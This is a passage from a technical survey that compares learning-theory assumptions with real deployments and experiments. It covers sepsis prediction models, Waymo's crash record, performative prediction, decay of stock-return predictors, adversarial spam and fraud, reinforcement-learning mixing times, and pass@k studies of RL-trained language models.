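Published comparisons have found mixed effects of monotonicity constraints on accuracy. Arie Ben-David, Leon Sterling and TriDat Tran reported in 2009 that adding monotonicity to learning algorithms can reduce their accuracy. Aishwarya Sivaraman and colleagues found in 2020 that neural networks could predict better on real datasets when training included corrections for violations of monotonicity. In the same year, Serena Wang and Maya Gupta applied monotonicity constraints to data on credit and law school students, mainly to prevent a model from penalising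 people for good attributes. Accuracy fell only slightly.

A monotonicity constraint can help most where data are scarce, as with the customers who are many months behind. It does harm where the true effect changes direction. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a model of medical risk should not be monotone in temperature.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died.

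In the original project, a neural network was the most accurate model. It ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor with probability 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of attributes. But another model, made of readable rules, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody could see.

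Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of asthmatic patients and 11% of others would die with ordinary care, but asthmatic patients receive intensive care, which reduces their death rate to 6%. The records then show death rates of 6% and 11%. A model that predicts these rates is accurate on the records and on new patients who receive the same care. If a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because the model predicts a low risk, their death rate rises to 15% or more.

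A monotone constraint only partly solves this problem. If the model cannot predict a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients, it fits the records best by predicting the same rate for both groups. When one patient in ten has asthma, that rate is 10.5%, still well below the 15% risk that asthmatic patients face with ordinary care. The constraint also makes the model less accurate on a test set drawn from the same records, so an analyst who chose models by test accuracy would reject the constrained one. The records contain no outcomes for asthmatic patients under ordinary care, and more records of the same kind would not add any.

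Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute and a limited number of terms for pairs of attributes. It was about as accurate as the more opaque methods they tried, and a doctor could inspect and correct each curve. The model again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

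### Parity in nature and in records

Langford was surprised to see a parity target at all, and few cases are documented. One of the clearest is survival in fruit flies, which David Page and Soumya Ray used in 2003 to motivate a method for growing decision trees. A gene called *Sex-lethal* must be active in females and inactive in males, so changing either a fly's sex or the gene's activity alone turns survival into death, or the reverse. If half the flies are female and the gene is active in half of each sex, neither attribute alone helps predict survival.

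RNA molecules are another example. Parts of the molecule fold into stems held together by matching pairs of bases. A mutation in one base of a pair breaks the match, but a suitable mutation in the other base restores it. People also design some parities. For example, the last digit of a bank card number is a check digit, chosen so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid.

The evidence is weaker in human disease. Marylyn Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2001 that a combination of four genetic variants was associated with breast cancer, although none had a significant effect alone. The study had 200 patients and 200 controls, and searching through many combinations in a sample of that size can easily turn up a chance pattern.

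Many learning methods would miss parities, so the lack of reports is not strong evidence that parities are rare. Factorial experiments give better evidence because they test every combination of several factors. In 2006, Xiang Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 40% of single factors had a clear effect, and about 11% of pairs interacted. Among pairs in which neither factor had a clear effect by itself, as in a parity, fewer than 1% interacted. Most of the experiments were in engineering and science, so that figure may not apply to social data.

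### The shape of real inputs

Inputs that are uniform on a sphere look the same from every direction. Real tables don't have this symmetry, because each column has its own meaning and distribution. In the Taiwanese data, 49% of customers have the same repayment status.

Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux showed in 2022 that the directions affect how well learning methods perform. Methods based on decision trees beat neural networks on tables in their original form, but the neural networks did better after the researchers rotated the data at random, so that each new column mixed all the old ones. Such a rotation would not change the distribution of uniform or standard Gaussian inputs.

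Images are even further from uniform. Neighbouring pixels in a picture usually have similar colours, whereas nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like static. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions of variation around a typical picture. Their estimates for ImageNet ranged from 26 to 43, although a picture at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers. This helps explain how a network can learn from about a million pictures, which would be a tiny sample of a space with 150,528 independent directions.

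Langford's answer that inputs are not uniformly distributed therefore still holds for raw data. But many systems now learn in two stages. A network first turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a simple classifier then learns from the representations. Some methods train the network to spread the representations evenly.

Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola analysed one such family, contrastive learning, in 2020. The network scales each representation to length 1, which places it on a sphere. Training pulls together the representations of two altered versions of the same picture and pushes those of different pictures apart. Wang and Isola measured the spread by averaging exp(−2d²) over pairs of pictures, where d is the distance between their representations. A pair at the same point contributes 1, and a pair at opposite points of the sphere contributes about 0.0003.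 The average is lowest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere.

LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, instead trains a network to produce representations with a standard Gaussian distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, this distribution minimises the error of later predictors when the task is not yet known. The method projects the representations onto many random directions and penalises the network if the values along a direction don't follow a standard bell curve. A distribution is standard Gaussian exactly when all its projections are standard bell curves, so checking enough directions is a good approximation to checking the whole distribution.

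Theorems about halfspaces and active learning may therefore apply, at least approximately, to the simple classifier in the second stage. This requires inputs that resemble the network's training data, because a network that spreads photographs evenly may put all X-ray images in one small region. The theorems also make assumptions about labels, such as a halfspace boundary through the centre, and evenly spread representations do not guarantee that these hold.

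## Records of deployed systems, markets and opponents

When a hospital or a trader acts on a predictor, its use can change the data that follow, whereas a dataset stays the same while auditors examine it. Seldin classifies online learning problems partly by "environmental resistance", and records from practice can be ordered the same way, from environments that change for reasons unrelated to the predictor, to those where people react to it without trying to defeat it, to those where opponents try to defeat it.

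### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

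Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model scored a random hospitalisation with sepsis above a random one without it with probability 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives Epic's own range as 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis. These alerts caught 33% of the sepsis cases, whereas alerts on a random 18% of hospitalisations would have caught about 18%.

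Drift between 2015 and 2018 may explain some of this gap, but the two tests also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. Counting scores from after that point would credit the model for detecting what doctors already suspected, so the Michigan team left those scores out.

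Performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These differences are between places, so they don't show that the model got worse over time.

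Epic's second version, from 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly with probability 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. This time the outside results agreed with the developer's results of 0.83 to 0.86.

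Even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of patients with an alert did not have sepsis. A hospital therefore needs its own records to choose a threshold, even if it trusts the published accuracy.

### Models that age

To measure ageing, researchers have to follow one model in one setting. In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained models on 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to predict acute kidney injury, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A ranking measure such as the one in the sepsis studies would not have shown this overestimation. If a model predicts 20%, 10% and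 5% for three groups whose true risks have fallen to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, it still ranks them correctly, but a hospital that treats everyone above 8% will treat the second group when its true risk is only 5%.

In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues studied how models age by training four kinds of model on 32 datasets from four industries and testing them on later data. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly. Because the deployments were simulated, nobody had retired the worst models before the researchers could count them.

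Data can also change suddenly after a system is deployed. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan had switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and was causing false alerts. Monitoring tests can detect such a change only after it has begun.

### Waymo's average and its freeway failures

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes a reduction of 841 crashes over 271 million miles. That implies Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

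*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, also reports a large reduction, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage would probably shrink even with the same software.

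On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

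Waymo's good average and the ban are compatible. If one mile in 100,000 passed a construction closure (an invented figure), that would be about 2,700 of the 271 million miles. Human drivers' implied rate is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At 50 times that rate near closures, Waymo's cars would have had about half a crash there on average, too few to notice among 185 crashes. Even no crashes in those 2,700 miles would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate there was less than about 290 times the human average.

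Incidents without a crash are more informative here because they are more frequent. But three cars in one closure are not three independent observations, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Human drivers' lapses are less closely related.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A traffic jam may depend on the car's forecast, whereas a construction closure does not. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper replaces the single fixed distribution with a rule that assigns a distribution D(θ) to each predictor θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ), the distribution that results from using θ.

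Suppose a traffic service publishes the expected delay on a motorway. If it forecasts no delay, everyone takes the motorway and the delay is 30 minutes. For each minute of forecast delay, enough drivers switch to side roads to shorten the real delay by half a minute, so a forecast of θ minutes produces a delay of 30 − θ/2 minutes. Each week the service retrains by setting its forecast to the previous week's average delay.

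If the first forecast is zero, the next ones are 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces a delay of 20, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a predictor performatively stable. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the delay would be 30 minus the forecast, and the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 30 for ever, although a forecast of 15 would be right every week.

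Retraining is guaranteed to settle if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, its gradient must change at a rate of at most β as the coefficients or the data change, and the sensitivity ε must be less than γ/β. The sensitivity limits how far the distribution can move when the predictor's coefficients change by one unit. Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. For the squared loss in the traffic example, β and γ are equal, so the factor is ε, which is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. With a finite sample in each round, their guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β), and the predictor only comes close to the stable one.

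The theorem also assumes that the same predictor always produces the same distribution. This assumption would fail if drivers gradually came to trust the forecasts less, or if a new bypass opened.

A stable predictor does not always have the lowest risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and a hypothetical bank gives a similar example. Half the applicants look risky and half look safe. If the bank forecasts a 50% default rate for everyone, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones default. The bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, so each percentage point above or below 50% moves the default rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are about 77% and 23%, and both come true. Forecasts of 90% and 10% lead to default rates of 80% and 20%, so they are wrong, yet their average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable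 forecasts. Their error is lower because they make borrowers more predictable, but they also cause more of the risky applicants to default.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that this framework leaves out the case in which nobody uses a predictor, so it cannot express the effect of introducing one. The sepsis study has a related problem, because only the new version's alerts reached clinicians, while the old version ran silently. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore help bring about the outcome it predicts, which favours the new version in the comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions silently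 would have avoided this bias, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

### Stock-market predictors after publication

*Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* uses the stock market as an example of an adversarial situation where the IID assumption is unreasonable. If a pattern in past prices shows that certain shares will rise, traders who buy them push the price up early, which weakens the pattern, even though most traders don't care whether somebody else's predictor fails.

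McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest, which earns money if those shares fall. The average return was 0.582% a month over the periods that the original studies used.

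Returns could decline after that period for two reasons. Academics publish the predictors that did well, including some that were merely lucky, much as ERM favours predictors with lucky scores. Traders may also act on the published predictors. The first effect should appear as soon as the original sample ends, and the second mainly after publication, which came an average of 56 months later. McLean and Pontiff therefore measured returns separately in the gap and after publication. Returns were 26% lower than in the original sample during the gap and 58% lower after publication. Since a few traders may have read early drafts, 26% is an upper limit on the statistical bias, and the remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication.

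Falling trading costs might also have weakened every predictor over the years. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month, and still found a 53% decline after publication. Other evidence also suggests that traders weakened the predictors by exploiting them. After publication, short selling increased in the shares that the predictor rated badly. Returns also stayed higher for predictors based on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where exploiting a pattern is less attractive.

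Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on whether publication weakens predictors of stock returns. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published predictors. After those periods, these ratios kept 51% of their original returns and the published predictors kept 53%. If academic journals had alerted traders, the published predictors should have lost more.

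Traders may still have caused much of the decline, since they can search accounting data without reading journals. Returns on the ratios that did best between 1963 and 1980 did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, which is hard to explain if the original results were mostly luck. These returns later fell to about 40% of their original level. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) cautions that a fall in returns does not by itself show that crowding by investors caused it.

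The most recent figures are lower still. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return of about 200 published strategies before trading costs:

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies only | 0.26% | 0.07% |

They also estimated how much of the remaining variation between strategies was luck by dividing each strategy's average return by its standard error. If every true return were zero, chance alone would give these ratios a variance of about 1. For larger companies after 2005 the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the variation was real. The best strategy earned 0.66% a month, but only 0.06% after correction for luck.

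New methods can still find patterns that predict returns. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent predicted daily share returns in 2025 and 2026 well enough to beat the market by a statistically significant margin. The record is short, and judging by the older strategies, the advantage may shrink if many traders adopt similar agents.

### Spam, card fraud and poisoned data

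Spammers and fraudsters want predictors to fail. In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb examined more than a million spam messages that a public archive had collected over three years, and tracked the tricks that a widely used filter could detect. Some tricks almost disappeared, but others remained common throughout. Spammers therefore adapt, but more slowly than the opponent in a worst-case theorem, perhaps because many recipients have poor filters and old tricks still work on them.

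Fraudsters can also switch to other kinds of fraud. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, which made stolen and copied cards harder to use in shops. Losses from fraud by telephone, post and internet rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Online shopping grew over the same years, so not all of the rise was a response to the new cards. Regret does not account for this kind of response, because it is calculated by scoring other policies on the recorded sequence.

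Fraud records also have gaps, because an unusual kind of fraud that raises no alert and that no customer notices is never recorded as fraud. Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million card transactions over three years. Investigators could check only a few alerts each day, and the bank learned about other frauds much later, when customers complained. Only transactions that the filter flagged could therefore be labeled quickly. The researchers obtained more accurate alerts by training one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then combining them.

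Some opponents interfere with the training data, which theorists model as malicious noise. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter in late 2017 and early 2018. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users taught it to post abuse. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. None of these reports gives the corruption rate β that the theorems require, and the attempts that defenders discover may be the less skilful ones.

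### War

*Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* also mentions war, and a recent example is Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks the rate had fallen to 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

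Suppose an officer had recorded 70 hits in the first 100 shots. Under the IID assumption, Hoeffding's inequality gives a hit rate between 56% and 84% with 95% confidence. That range would have described the shell fairly well before the jamming changed. More shots in the first week would have narrowed the interval and made the later rate look even less plausible.

An older case shows that some wartime data look random. In 1946 the actuary R. D. Clarke divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted where 537 German flying bombs had fallen. If each bomb had landed in a random square, about 227 squares would have had no hits and about 99 would have had two. The actual numbers were 229 and 93. The bombs were too inaccurate to be aimed at a particular neighbourhood, so independent uniform draws described their positions within this area well, even though an enemy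 had launched them. But the enemy chose which city to attack and when, and Clarke's counts would not have helped predict those choices.

Whether the IID assumption is reasonable in war therefore depends on how precisely the opponent can control the quantity in question. Langford's verdict is right about the accuracy of a weapon that the opponent can jam, but it is too broad because it also covers the exact landing point of a weapon that nobody can aim.

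### Missing control groups and unreported failures

An organisation that adopts a predictor usually adopts it for everyone at once, so nobody observes what would have happened without it. Epic's first sepsis model is a rare exception. In a trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 patients at a Cleveland emergency department to care with or without the model's alerts. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. A model that ranks patients poorly in one hospital can therefore speed up treatment in another, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

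Waymo uses human drivers as a control group, but trips were not randomly assigned to its cars or to human drivers. Analysts therefore have to adjust for differences in roads and driving conditions, and more miles of driving would not reduce errors in that adjustment. IIHS also says the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

Reporting is selective in both directions. Journalists cover spectacular failures and ignore a filter that works for ten years, but banks have little reason to publish the weaknesses of their fraud filters, and traders keep profitable patterns to themselves. Outside tests of the sepsis models come mostly from large health systems with their own researchers, although by August 2025 the second version was in use at 731 hospitals. Organisations also tend to retire models that fail, so a collection of models with long service records will make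 ageing look milder than it is.

Different starting dates can partly make up for a missing control group. McLean and Pontiff could compare predictors in the same month because journals had published only some of them by then. A hospital group could do something similar by switching on a new model at a few randomly chosen hospitals each month and comparing their patients with those at hospitals still waiting for it.

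## Measurements in reinforcement learning environments

Researchers can check Langford's reinforcement learning assumptions more directly in games and simulators than in hospitals or markets, because they can run a simulated process for millions of steps, restart it at will and sometimes list every state it can reach.

### Mixing times in Atari games

In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) joined seven Atari games, including Pong and Breakout, into one long process. A policy plays one game for a fixed number of steps and then moves to another at random. They did the same with five simulated robots. For each game they used a published policy that already played well, so no learning took place during the measurements.

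Riemer and colleagues first ran the process long enough to estimate its long-run average reward. Then, for a sample of starting states, they counted the steps until the average reward came within a given percentage of that value. This measure is Kearns and Singh's return mixing time, but averaged over starting states instead of taken from the worst one.

With seven games of 10,000 steps each, playing every game once takes 70,000 steps. The mixing time was shorter than 70,000 steps only if the researchers tolerated an error of more than 30%. It grew roughly in proportion to both the number of games (from two to six) and the length of each game (from 1,000 to 30,000 steps). A common experiment uses six games of 50 million steps each, for which Riemer and colleagues extrapolate a mixing time of about 5 billion steps for an error of 10%, and 15 billion for 5%.

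A rough calculation makes these figures plausible. Five billion steps cover 100 visits to randomly chosen games. If a game's reward rate typically differs from the average across games by as much as that average, the mean over 100 visits has a typical error of 10% of the average.

The researchers chose how long each game lasted, so part of this growth results from that choice. They also prove that mixing times grow at least as fast as some power of the number of states, for a broad family of problems that can be scaled up. But the theorem assumes that the starting state eventually stops mattering under every policy, which excludes the processes that Langford thought never mix. The measurements show how slow mixing can become, but not how many real processes never mix.

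In a smaller experiment, a learner moved around a three-dimensional grid towards a goal that changed at fixed intervals. After 10,000 steps it was nearly perfect when there was only one goal, but hardly better than random when there were many goals and long intervals. But at the longest interval it had seen only one goal by the end of training, so its failure on the others is unsurprising.

### Training with and without resets

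Most game experiments avoid slow mixing by resetting the game after every episode. Atari games usually begin in one of only 30 states, as Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. After a reset, what happens no longer depends on earlier episodes, provided the policy is fixed and the starting state is chosen at random. The episodes are then IID, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their total rewards, however slowly the game would mix without resets. A learner that falls into a trap loses at most the rest of that episode.

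Resetting a robot and its surroundings takes work. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) describes experiments in which a person, a scripted movement, a second robot or a purpose-built device did this. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that some standard algorithms don't need resets in principle, but that removing resets had led to failure on difficult tasks.

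One solution is to train a second policy that undoes what the first has done. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), the learner also abandons an attempt early if it seems likely to end in a state from which it cannot return. In simulation, this reduced the number of manual resets and taught the learner to avoid unsafe states, though early in training it could not predict which actions were irreversible. In *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), a real robot used a similar second policy to learn four manipulation tasks from camera images without repeated resets.

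Mixing depends on the policy as well as the environment. A robot arm that leaves objects where they fall may never return to the original arrangement, but the same arm can return to it regularly by tidying up. Some mistakes, such as breaking a wine glass, are irreversible under any policy.

### Theoretical bounds and actual training times

When a learner can reset its environment, the length of an episode matters instead of the mixing time, but the learner may still need an enormous number of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE to test whether theory predicts that number. It contains 155 deterministic environments from Atari, the Procgen game benchmark and the MiniGrid grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state and transition in each environment, and some environments had tens of millions of states.

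They then ran two standard algorithms for five million steps. PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, found an optimal policy in 95 environments, and DQN, which estimates the values of actions, did so in 117. The table compares PPO's results with several bounds on the number of steps needed. T is the episode length, A the number of actions and S the number of states.

| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical factor by which it is wrong | Correct predictions of PPO's success |
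|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Systematic exploration, S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The worst-case bound is almost useless, since predicting success everywhere would be right in 61% of cases. The bound for systematic exploration is usually about the right size but doesn't show which environments are hard. This bound applies to algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states, such as E³, whereas PPO and DQN explore largely at random.

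The effective horizon is based on a surprising pattern in the data. In 104 of the 155 environments, a player can act optimally by always choosing the action that would bring the highest average reward if all later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. Over an episode this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps, which equals T²·Aᴴ if H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, with three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 5.

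A lock with 20 yes/no choices shows what H measures. If the lock gives a reward only when all 20 choices are right, random playouts after a correct first choice succeed about once in 524,288 tries, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If it instead gives one unit of reward for each correct choice before the first mistake, a correct first choice leads to an average total reward of about 2 and a wrong one leads to none, so a few playouts are enough to identify the correct choice. This remains true if the lock gives the same total reward only at the end of the episode.

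For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. This is far more than PPO and DQN needed (fewer than 1.5 million each), but far below the worst-case bound of about 10²⁵.

The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results than for planning an experiment, because calculating it requires a complete list of states. It is also worse than the planning-window bound at predicting the effects of some changes to an environment. When the researchers added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the effective horizon's predictions of how much DQN would speed up correlated at 0.35 with the actual changes, compared with 0.70 for the bound's predictions.

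### Accuracy where the learner goes

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made the same environments random by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of them, choosing each action as if all later actions would be random still earned at least 95% of the optimal reward.

The SQIRL algorithm uses a neural network to estimate values and learns the policy one step at a time, starting with step 1. To learn the policy for step 10, it runs many episodes with the policies already learned for the first nine steps and random actions afterwards. It therefore reaches step 10 with the same distribution of states as the finished policy will. SQIRL thus generates the state distributions that somebody has to supply for policy search by dynamic programming.

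SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. In a few environments, it failed while PPO or DQN succeeded. Its guarantee requires a small effective horizon and a network that is accurate on average over the data SQIRL collects, but it doesn't require Langford's "small approximation error everywhere".

### Varying the data for offline learners

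An offline learner cannot collect more data, so researchers have tested how its performance depends on the data it is given. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), DQN was unreliable even on data with high rewards, but it improved substantially in every environment when the data had to include a wide range of actions. Conservative Q-Learning uses pessimistic estimates and gained little from the extra variety, which fits the theory.

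*Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that records from a better policy for coordinating a fleet of vehicles did not necessarily produce a better learner. Data with little variety were good enough only if they came from an expert. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which concerns decisions in very large populations, performance correlated strongly with the number of different state-action pairs in the records. The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered less, except when the behaviour was expert or completely random.

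Even data from random behaviour can be useful for training. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a learner to schedule jobs, and again the variety of the data mattered more than its quality. The paper's explanation is that the rewards match the final objective exactly and every schedule takes the same number of steps. A maze lacks these advantages, since random behaviour may never reach the exit.

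These counts of distinct pairs only roughly measure coverage as the theorems define it. A dataset may contain a million pairs and still lack the one that a good policy needs. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that learners often failed because they met unfamiliar states when deployed. It recommends broad data, particularly around the states an optimal policy is likely to visit. Whoever collects the data therefore needs some idea of which states a good policy visits, much as in Langford's "known optimal state distribution".

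### Whether training finds new solutions

Developers often take a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text, and train it further with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Each problem starts independently of the last, so mixing is not an issue. But the first correct answers have to come from the base model. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, eight sampled answers will almost certainly all be wrong.

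In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning enables a model to do more than its base model already could. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Trained models did better at k = 1, but base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

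A trained model can score higher than its base model on pass@1 but lower on pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training changes the solve rates to 90% and 0.01%, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to about 51%.

Yue and colleagues found that, on one contest, almost all the problems a model could solve after reinforcement learning were ones its base model could also solve. By contrast, when a small model learned from a stronger model's written solutions, its pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) rose at every k. They conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found more questions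 with a verified correct answer only before training than questions with one only after.

One objection is that a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if a verifier also accepts the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand. On a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, they found valid solutions from the base model for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, but on AIME they could check only a handful of problems.

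Controlled experiments have given mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved accuracy on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that models almost never solved before training. Afterwards, the models could combine skills they had learned separately, but still failed when the solution had to take a qualitatively different form. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only when the base model had room to improve and the training problems were just within its reach.

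### Studies from 2026

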